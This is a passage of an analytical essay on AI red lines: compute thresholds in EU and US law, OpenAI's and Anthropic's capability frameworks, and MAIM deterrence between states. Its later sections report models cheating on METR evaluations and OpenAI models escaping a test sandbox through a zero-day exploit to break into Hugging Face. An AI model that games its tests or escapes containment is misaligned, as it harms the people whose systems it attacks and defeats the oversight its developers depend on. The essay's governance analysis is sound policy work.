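| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

If models became dangerous at 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order, then three years later a developer could build an equally dangerous model while staying well under the European limit, even at the slower rate. The calculation is crude, because one average rate cannot hold for every ability, and nobody knew in 2023 what a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could do.

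This seems to be a reason to lower the thresholds, but almost everyone lobbying the Commission wants the European one raised. The two sides have different purposes in mind. If a threshold is meant to catch any model that could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If it is meant to single out the most advanced models, it has to rise with the largest training runs, which have grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Starting from 10²⁵, after two years the first kind of threshold would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴, if efficiency improves threefold a year, and the second would rise to 2.5 × 10²⁶, so one number cannot serve both purposes.

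The EU's definition serves the second purpose because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. California's legislators also regulated frontier models, but they wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may later pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

### Compute that the threshold misses

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is the best-known critic of these limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her judgement that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her reasons include algorithmic progress and the fact that developers can now improve a model a great deal with compute that the thresholds count poorly or not at all.

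Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, in which a model that has already learned from a mass of text practises on particular problems. Developers previously used about a hundred times as much compute for the first stage, pre-training, as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, the newer methods gave the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training as the older ones did with $200 million and $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate.

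A threshold set between the two models' total training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. More generally, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If the outside estimate for GPT-4 is right, they used under 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the American threshold. Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that this was probably temporary. Post-training started from such a small base that developers could multiply it without adding much to total compute, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

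The compute used to run a model after training is harder to deal with. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on one try in five. If the user can recognise a right answer, ten tries will produce at least one 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), with no change in training compute. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model below a threshold could in this way become as powerful as models above it, though he doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times the usual compute. A threshold that included this compute would depend on how each customer uses the model, which the developer cannot know before training. Ord suggests that a second, lower threshold for some systems might keep the approach workable.

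Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, is another way to gain ability with little compute. The EU has tried to close this gap by counting more kinds of compute. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Act's preamble includes pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation in the total. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the original model's compute also counts towards a distilled one. That makes sense when one company owns both models, but a company that distils a rival's model through its public interface does not know how much compute the rival used and has good reason not to disclose the copying.

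The Commission also had to set a threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. They take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent, so nearly all of it falls below the threshold, including fine-tuning that removes safeguards.

### Moving the threshold or leaving it

Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without new legislation. Because lawmakers made clear from the start that the threshold could change, changing it should look less like a retreat.

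Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted to raise the EU AI Act's training compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned about AI risk, also supported a revision. That November, CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, called the threshold "outdated" (Euronews, 2025). The Commission listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April, however, it had not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the official text of 27 July, after the EU had amended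 other parts of the Act.

I think the Commission's hesitation is understandable. A higher threshold may be right on the merits, but critics would call it deregulation because firms that would escape their duties are asking for it. A new number is also hard to choose. Powers of ten are the only obvious points on this scale, so a limit of 3 × 10²⁵ would look like the result of haggling over particular companies' models, while moving to 10²⁶ would raise the limit tenfold.

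If the threshold stays fixed, it will cover a growing number of models, and regulators will have less time for the few that matter most. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore only halve the number of models covered, and that number would keep rising. The forecast came out in April 2025, before GPT-5 showed that a leading developer might choose a smaller training run, so it may be too high.

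The same forecast also covers a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. It would catch about 14 to 16 models a year, and nobody would have to decide when to change it. However, the compute used in the largest run is often a trade secret, and one company's giant model would immediately raise the threshold and release its rivals from their duties.

Governments can change a threshold most easily before anyone has to comply with it. The Commission also uses compute to decide which models count as general-purpose. After a public consultation in 2025, it raised its proposed figure to 10²³, and nobody described this as a retreat. It had noticed that the models below that level came mostly from academic groups.

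### Adding other criteria

New York and California combine compute thresholds with financial ones. New York's legislature first passed a bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version follows California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Both states now reserve their heaviest duties for developers that have passed 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

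Revenue indicates which companies can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers would face only the lighter duties. California and New York impose the heavier duties only on companies that meet both criteria, so a company can avoid them by missing either one, much as Nvidia avoided the first chip rule by lowering only the transfer rate.

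In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the leading models. It may consider the number of parameters, the training data, test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools. This is a reasonable answer to GPT-5, but it gives up the advantages of a compute threshold, because officials have to judge each model after it exists and developers cannot predict the result. Heim and Koessler see more promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for improvements in efficiency. Regulators would then have to agree on g, the factor by which efficiency improves each year. After two years, the totals for g = 3 and g = 6 differ by a factor of four.

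### Staying just below

There is little evidence that developers trim their training runs to stay under a threshold. Most leading companies no longer publish their training compute, so outsiders could not see a cluster of models just below a threshold, such as at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to competition and a shortage of time, and does not mention regulation.

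Developers also have a much weaker incentive than Nvidia did to stay just under a threshold. Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales to protect, whereas a developer that stays under 10²⁵ avoids some testing and reporting, much of which large companies do anyway. But a small cut in compute is easy to make up. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, about two months of progress would make up for cutting a run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁵, while a cut from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would take just over two years to make up. Any developers trimming their runs are therefore probably mid-sized companies whose models would otherwise land slightly above the limit.

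Such a company could stay under the threshold without training less. It could leave the compute used to generate some synthetic data out of its total, or assume that its chips worked less efficiently than they did. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) treats such gaps as reasons to tighten the rules rather than abandon compute thresholds. European developers must send the Commission their estimate and method when they notify it, but a developer that estimates its total at 9 × 10²⁴ has nothing to notify. The Commission would have to suspect the model before asking for the developer's calculation.

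## AI developers' own capability thresholds

Developers can test a model directly for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, instead of relying on training compute. The leading companies have published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic was the first to do so, in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

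These thresholds are red lines only by analogy, because the company that declares the limit is also the one that may cross it. In the enforcement condition, K is what the company alone loses by stopping work while rivals carry on. It is weighed mainly against A, the damage to the company's standing with customers, employees and officials if it breaks its word. California can fine a developer for violating its own published framework, which adds a little to the incentive to stop, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

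### Three frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI promises safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI promises safeguards while it is still developing the model. A group of senior staff recommends which level applies, and the company's leadership decides.

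Anthropic used numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each a set of safeguards that a model would need once it passed a given threshold. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because it did not know what such models would be like. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels" and tests meant to detect when a model is getting close to one. The February 2025 version said that whether the company adopted some protections might depend on whether its rivals adopted similar ones.

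Most of these levels are imprecise. Stelling and colleagues of the safety group SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. SaferAI designed the benchmark to be demanding, but a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

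### A number for automated AI research

AI self-improvement is the exception, because OpenAI and Anthropic both specify a speed. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Nothing distinctive happens at a doubling or at a fivefold increase, so both numbers are arbitrary. OpenAI calls its speed test a lagging indicator. Three months at five times the 2024 pace would produce fifteen months of progress before the company could be sure it had crossed the line.

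In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger report on interviews held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they were split on whether red lines would help.

One forecaster objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a score on a coding test is easy to check but may have little to do with runaway self-improvement. A researcher at a leading company thought verification would be "a nightmare". Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable systems for internal use, where outsiders could hardly tell if a red line had been crossed. Others worried that a limit set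 too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless.

Almost all participants preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. One former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which fairly summarizes its appeal and its defects. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so their reasons are more informative than the number who held each view. Reporting doesn't remove the need for a limit, because somebody still has to decide which report should lead to action.

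### How OpenAI's Critical level changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a Critical level, but the 2025 version changed both the level's definition and the promise attached to it. A zero-day exploit is a working method of attacking software through a flaw its makers do not yet know about.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Zero-day exploits "across all software projects", or new attack strategies against well-defended targets from a general goal | Zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or the same new strategies |
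| Biology and chemistry | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, lets anyone create a known one, or makes one unaided | The clause on "anyone" is gone |
| AI research | Does AI research fully autonomously | Superhuman research agent, or a fivefold speed-up |
| Persuasion | Could convince almost anyone to act against their interest | No longer a tracked field |
| On reaching Critical | Develop further only if safeguards cut the remaining risk to High or below | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

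The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made the cybersecurity threshold easier to reach, since no model could plausibly break all software, and the biology threshold harder to reach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, still found that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity "sounds extremely high". Less than seventeen months after publishing that threshold, OpenAI decided that one of its models had met it. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework, arguing that it did not fit the definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

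The new promise to halt is stricter in tone but easier to satisfy, because OpenAI writes the standard for ending the halt and judges whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI promised independent audits in 2023, but in 2025 it offered outside testing when it thinks this is warranted and "when available and feasible".

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must say so publicly, overall risk must not meaningfully rise, and it must remain more protective than the rival. Under that last condition, the least careful company sets the minimum for OpenAI's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

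### Why Anthropic dropped its pause

Anthropic's original policy was the strongest promise of the three. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

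Anthropic never had to pause. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 safeguards, mainly filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, for its model Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was over the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic (2026) described this as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished.

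Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the unconditional pause. It lists the same kinds of thresholds but separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two sometimes differ widely. For models that could help expert teams create new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses, but it recommends that the industry adopt protections that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat. Anthropic also promised public safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

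Anthropic gave three reasons. The ambiguous test results were weak public evidence that others should act, governments had moved slowly, and no single company could put some of the higher safeguards in place alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND has called "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relays a TIME quotation from one executive, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

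This argument has some force. If a rival would release a similar model three months later, a pause prevents only three months of harm, while K stays the same. But Anthropic admits it recognised in 2023 that one company might be unable to implement the later safeguards alone, and that it hoped governments would have stepped in by the time they were needed. It also concedes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others race on, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise before it had to give anything up to keep it.

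Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders consider the revision a broken commitment. He asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The weaker example to other companies is the more serious loss, because the original policy was partly meant to draw them into similar promises. Changing the text openly was still better than defining ASL-4 so loosely that any safeguards would satisfy it, an option Anthropic says it considered and rejected. A later edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions between April and July, so anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its policy must first check which version applies.

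### Cheating, autonomy and the attack on Hugging Face

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model in cybersecurity. Critics said the company had not put in place the safeguards against a misbehaving model that this level requires for wide in-house use. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for a long time without human direction, which it said the model had not shown. The critics' reading is more natural, because the 2025 text uses that phrase to describe the risk and attaches no such condition to its list of required safeguards.

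Measuring autonomy is difficult. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

How testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model tries ten tasks of equal length, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if testers throw those attempts out, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. That task length is beyond the model's horizon if cheating counts as failure, but within it under the other two methods. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest horizon estimate was more than 23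 times the lowest, a far wider range than in the dispute over Soviet test yields.

OpenAI has not defined long-range autonomy in hours, so even an agreed figure would not have settled the argument. Also, when cheating is scored as failure, a model that breaks into the system holding the answers fails the task even though it has demonstrated the ability that the threshold is about.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model used a zero-day vulnerability to escape a locked-down test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*, a report for Fortune, Nolan (2026) relayed the claim that OpenAI had already passed its own Critical threshold and so should have paused. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model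 had met the definition of Critical.

Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed, on a plain reading of the definition, but noted how OpenAI could disagree. The definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have included the most severe kind, which gives control of a computer's operating system. It also requires success against "many" systems. But the second half of the definition requires only a new strategy, carried out from start to finish against well-defended targets, and the attack came close to that.

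OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models had met the standard. It later said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and it named a different model as its first Critical one. When it announced that model's status, it did not explain why the unreleased model in the July attack had fallen short of Critical.

### Astra

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in a different model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. In 2023, OpenAI had worked through a similar hypothetical case in which its staff forecast six months ahead that a model would cross the threshold, and stopped training until they had safeguards ready.

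OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on OpenAI's latest models meant for release. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also required automated monitoring of Astra whenever the model used tools, which it estimated added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work covered. These measures were burdensome, but OpenAI attributed them to the Hugging Face attack as well as to the threshold.

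OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI suspected that some of the test material had leaked into the model's training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by human experts, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

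Two days later, OpenAI released Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. At first, the company limited the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitoring to catch the requests that Astra did not refuse.

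Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads "halt further development". Smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI can say that it specified the necessary safeguards before restarting the large run. But in the 2025 framework, it had also said it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way, and on 1 September OpenAI was still applying the 2025 definitions. The pause was a substantial response, but OpenAI decided its length and scope after the event.

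### What "cannot rule it out" settles

When a developer acts because it cannot rule out a danger, it accepts the burden of proof, as a cautious observer would want. Doubt then becomes a reason to act, whereas in 2013 doubt protected Syria.

How far this makes sense depends on the price of acting. Let p be the probability that a model is over the threshold, D the harm expected from treating such a model as safe, and C the cost of the response. The response is worthwhile when

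p × D ≥ C

If D is 100 and filters cost 2, a 2 percent chance of a crossing justifies them. If a long halt costs 50, the chance should be at least 50 percent. "Cannot rule it out" is therefore a good trigger for filters and a poor one for a halt, and the companies have behaved accordingly. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 filters on suspicion, at what it called reasonable cost, and abandoned the pause. OpenAI responded to its first doubts about Astra with tighter controls and a partial stop. But neither company had published which response went with which degree of confidence, so each could choose its response at the time. A framework could fix this by tying measures such as filters to a suspected crossing and measures such as a long halt to a probable one, much as graduated penalties distinguish small breaches from large ones.

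If every new model passes the quick biology tests, Anthropic can never rule out that a new model has crossed the threshold, and the threshold no longer separates one model from another. The safeguards stay on, which is useful, but crossing the threshold stops being an event that could persuade a rival or a government to act. Anthropic makes the same criticism of its own policy.

The doubt about Astra lasted 25 days because OpenAI could settle it by testing whether an exploit took over a computer. No equally quick test exists for whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, so a biological threshold could remain "possibly crossed" through several generations of models.

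## Proposals for AI red lines between states

OpenAI decided both that Astra had reached its Critical level and what to do about it. A government has no such control over another country's AI companies, and some strategists expect that it would eventually resort to threats. They propose that states deter one another from building AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. Other groups, mostly scientists and civil society organisations, want governments to agree on things that nobody may do with AI or let AI do. The deterrence proposals include a threat, but the act that would trigger it is hard to define, while the proposed prohibitions cover many specific acts without settling how violations would be punished.

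### Disabling a rival's project

The best-known deterrence proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It is named after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. The paper defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of such AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

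In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that powerful states would want to stop another country from developing machine scientists far better than human ones. A country with such AI might invent weapons that neutralise other countries' nuclear arsenals, and Russia, in their example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use the AI peacefully. Other countries would also be in danger if the developer lost control of it. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is now exposed enough that these states probably could stop the project.

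Hendrycks and Khoja predict that states will be tempted to sabotage one another, and they want to make that temptation less dangerous. They recommend talks about where the red lines are, mutual inspections, and a ladder of responses that begins with mild ones.

Under MAIM, states threaten to act before a rival has done any harm, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is not encouraging, because the 2025 bombing may have left most of Iran's enrichment work intact in its stored uranium. AI developers also store their work, and David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a developer can restart from the last undamaged version of its model. He expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it.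 In war games he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going at a slower pace.

### What would count as a bid for dominance

The clearest proposed trigger is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as "fully autonomous AI research and development", distinct from today's research, in which AI assists people. They write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI by themselves.

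The word "fully" makes this sound like a salient limit, but it marks the far end of a smooth scale. Suppose AI does a share s of the research instantly, and people do the rest as slowly as before. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

In a simplified model, raising the automated share of AI research from 50 to 53 percent increases its speed from 2 to 2.1 times the normal rate, while going from 96 to 99 percent increases it from 25 to 100 times. The real increase would be less steep because experiments need computing time, but the pattern still affects where to put a limit. In uranium enrichment, by contrast, most of the work comes at the start, so an early limit prevents a great deal. An early limit on automated research would forbid useful software tools for little gain in safety, and a late one would leave hardly any time to react. A late limit would also be hard to monitor,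 because if spies estimated the share at 96 percent and could be wrong by two points, research might be running at anywhere from 17 to 50 times the normal speed.

The MIRI essay similarly argues that a government that waits until AIs are doing autonomous research is reacting about as late as it possibly could. AI's contribution to research also grows smoothly, which invites salami tactics. A government cannot look for a separate forbidden programme either, because training a model to program better will probably make it better at AI research too.

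Abecassis also argued that a recursion might be over too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it lasting months to years. They add that even if a recursion comes too close to superintelligence to serve as the limit, the inspections they propose would let states enforce an earlier limit.

A more basic reply is that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. That limit has held even though it is vague about the size of the attack, but everyone would know the day a national blackout happened. With AI research, governments might disagree about whether anything had happened at all.

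Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines are too vague, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) as an example. In the worst case, they say, the other side would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line. But a state that learns where the line is by being attacked has had no chance to comply, so the assurance that should accompany a threat comes too late.

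### When each month resembles the last

Even a government that takes the danger seriously may never find a good month to act. Suppose it could stop a rival's project at a cost K of 100, mostly the risk of war, and would suffer a loss L of 1,000 if the project succeeded. Each month there is a chance h of 0.5 percent that the project moves beyond its reach, and a chance q of 5 percent that the danger goes away, perhaps because the project stalls or the two governments reach a deal. Waiting one more month is better than attacking now if

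h × (L − K) < q × K

The left side is the extra loss from waiting too long, and the right side is the saving if the attack turns out to be unnecessary. Here they are 4.5 and 5, so the government waits. It waits again each month that the figures stay the same, until something changes, and about one time in eleven that change is the rival winning.

The government should attack once h, the monthly chance, exceeds about 0.56 percent. No intelligence agency could tell a monthly chance of 0.5 percent from one of 0.6 percent, so if h rises slowly, the government won't notice when it crosses the threshold. A rival who understands this has little reason to fear the threat. But a conspicuous event such as a nuclear test can multiply the estimate of h overnight.

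In the enforcement condition, d is close to zero because a month of AI research harms nobody abroad, so the case for acting depends entirely on V. The example also favors attacking by assuming that one attack ends the danger. If sabotage only causes a delay, as Abecassis expects, h has to be higher before attacking makes sense.

The same uncertainty can lead a government to attack too early. A government that wrongly put h at 2 percent would strike at once. By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead to premature attacks.

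### Seeing the project, and being seen as the aggressor

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find one another's progress harder to observe than MAIM assumes. Foreign governments would have to judge a model's abilities from a distance. Even its developers often cannot predict before training how good it will be at a given task, and they can improve it considerably afterward.

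*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states threaten sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To avoid this, he says, the state would have to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, which other states would resist as blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, with or without MAIM, poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence and intelligence agencies will spy on rival projects. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not make the race easier to observe. But poor visibility is still a problem for MAIM, because the policy depends on states seeing rival projects clearly.

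The RAND analysts also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the coercive act is the attempt to gain total dominance. They argue that norms will change as officials grasp the stakes, and compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

That may happen, but the reply works only if both governments see the project as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading AI companies plan for a recursion. The limit would therefore prohibit something that legal businesses have published plans to do, and a government whose companies came under attack would probably see this as an attack on its industry. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, and the priority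 that ranked highest for importance was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. That advice is hard to reconcile with MAIM, which asks governments to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation.

The RAND analysts also doubted that the threat would deter a determined rival. A state that halts its own programme loses about as much as it would if the programme were sabotaged. If success is worth 100 and the wasted investment is 10, going ahead has the higher expected value unless sabotage succeeds at least 91 percent of the time. Abecassis concludes that deterrence would have to rest on punishing the state more broadly, which is far more dangerous. He acknowledges that cautious leaders might give up even if sabotage were less likely to succeed.

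Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even if the rival goes ahead. The rival might choose safer methods to avoid provoking anyone, spend money on protection that it would otherwise spend on research, or reveal its intentions by refusing to talk. These benefits are real but more modest than preventing a bid for dominance.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are probably only months apart. They are also unsure that governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive AI improvement could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that analysts in Washington and Beijing already know this.

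### Earlier limits and better assurances

Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of computing power in one place. Both are easier to monitor than research. But the great powers already do both, so they would have to give up an existing capability, as Iran would have had to under a demand for zero enrichment. He admits this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

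Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two main obstacles. An incentive that restrains a government today may be trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger, and the government's intentions may change as domination comes within reach. A public promise would not help much either, because voters might not punish a president who gained by breaking his word to an adversary.

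They are more hopeful where rivals are uncertain. A government that doubts whether AI can deliver dominance, or whether Washington would use it to dominate, may need only a little reassurance to decide against a preventive war. A costly step that both sides can verify, such as a technical limit on what military AI systems can do, would presumably reassure it more than a speech would.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose preventing conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. This is in tension with MAIM, which relies on projects remaining vulnerable. If one state became resilient well before the other, its rival might attack while it still could, much as Israel worried that Iran's nuclear program would enter a "zone of immunity" from attack.

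### Agreed prohibitions

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, issued a joint statement in Beijing that proposed five red lines. Under these, AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, gain undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or mislead their makers about their ability to do any of these things. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched around the time of the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026.

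That December, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises their discussions and cautions that its lists do not represent full consensus. The Future Society, a nonprofit, organised the conference and helped to launch the Global Call, so it has a stake in AI red lines.

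The participants considered limits on how people use AI, how AI systems behave and what they are capable of. Most of the military proposals concern uses, and would forbid AI to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select and attack human targets without meaningful human control. Such limits are salient, and governments can accept them without giving up AI. The proposed limits on behaviour include a ban on secret coordination between AI systems, and those on capability include a ban on releasing systems with "superhuman persuasion".

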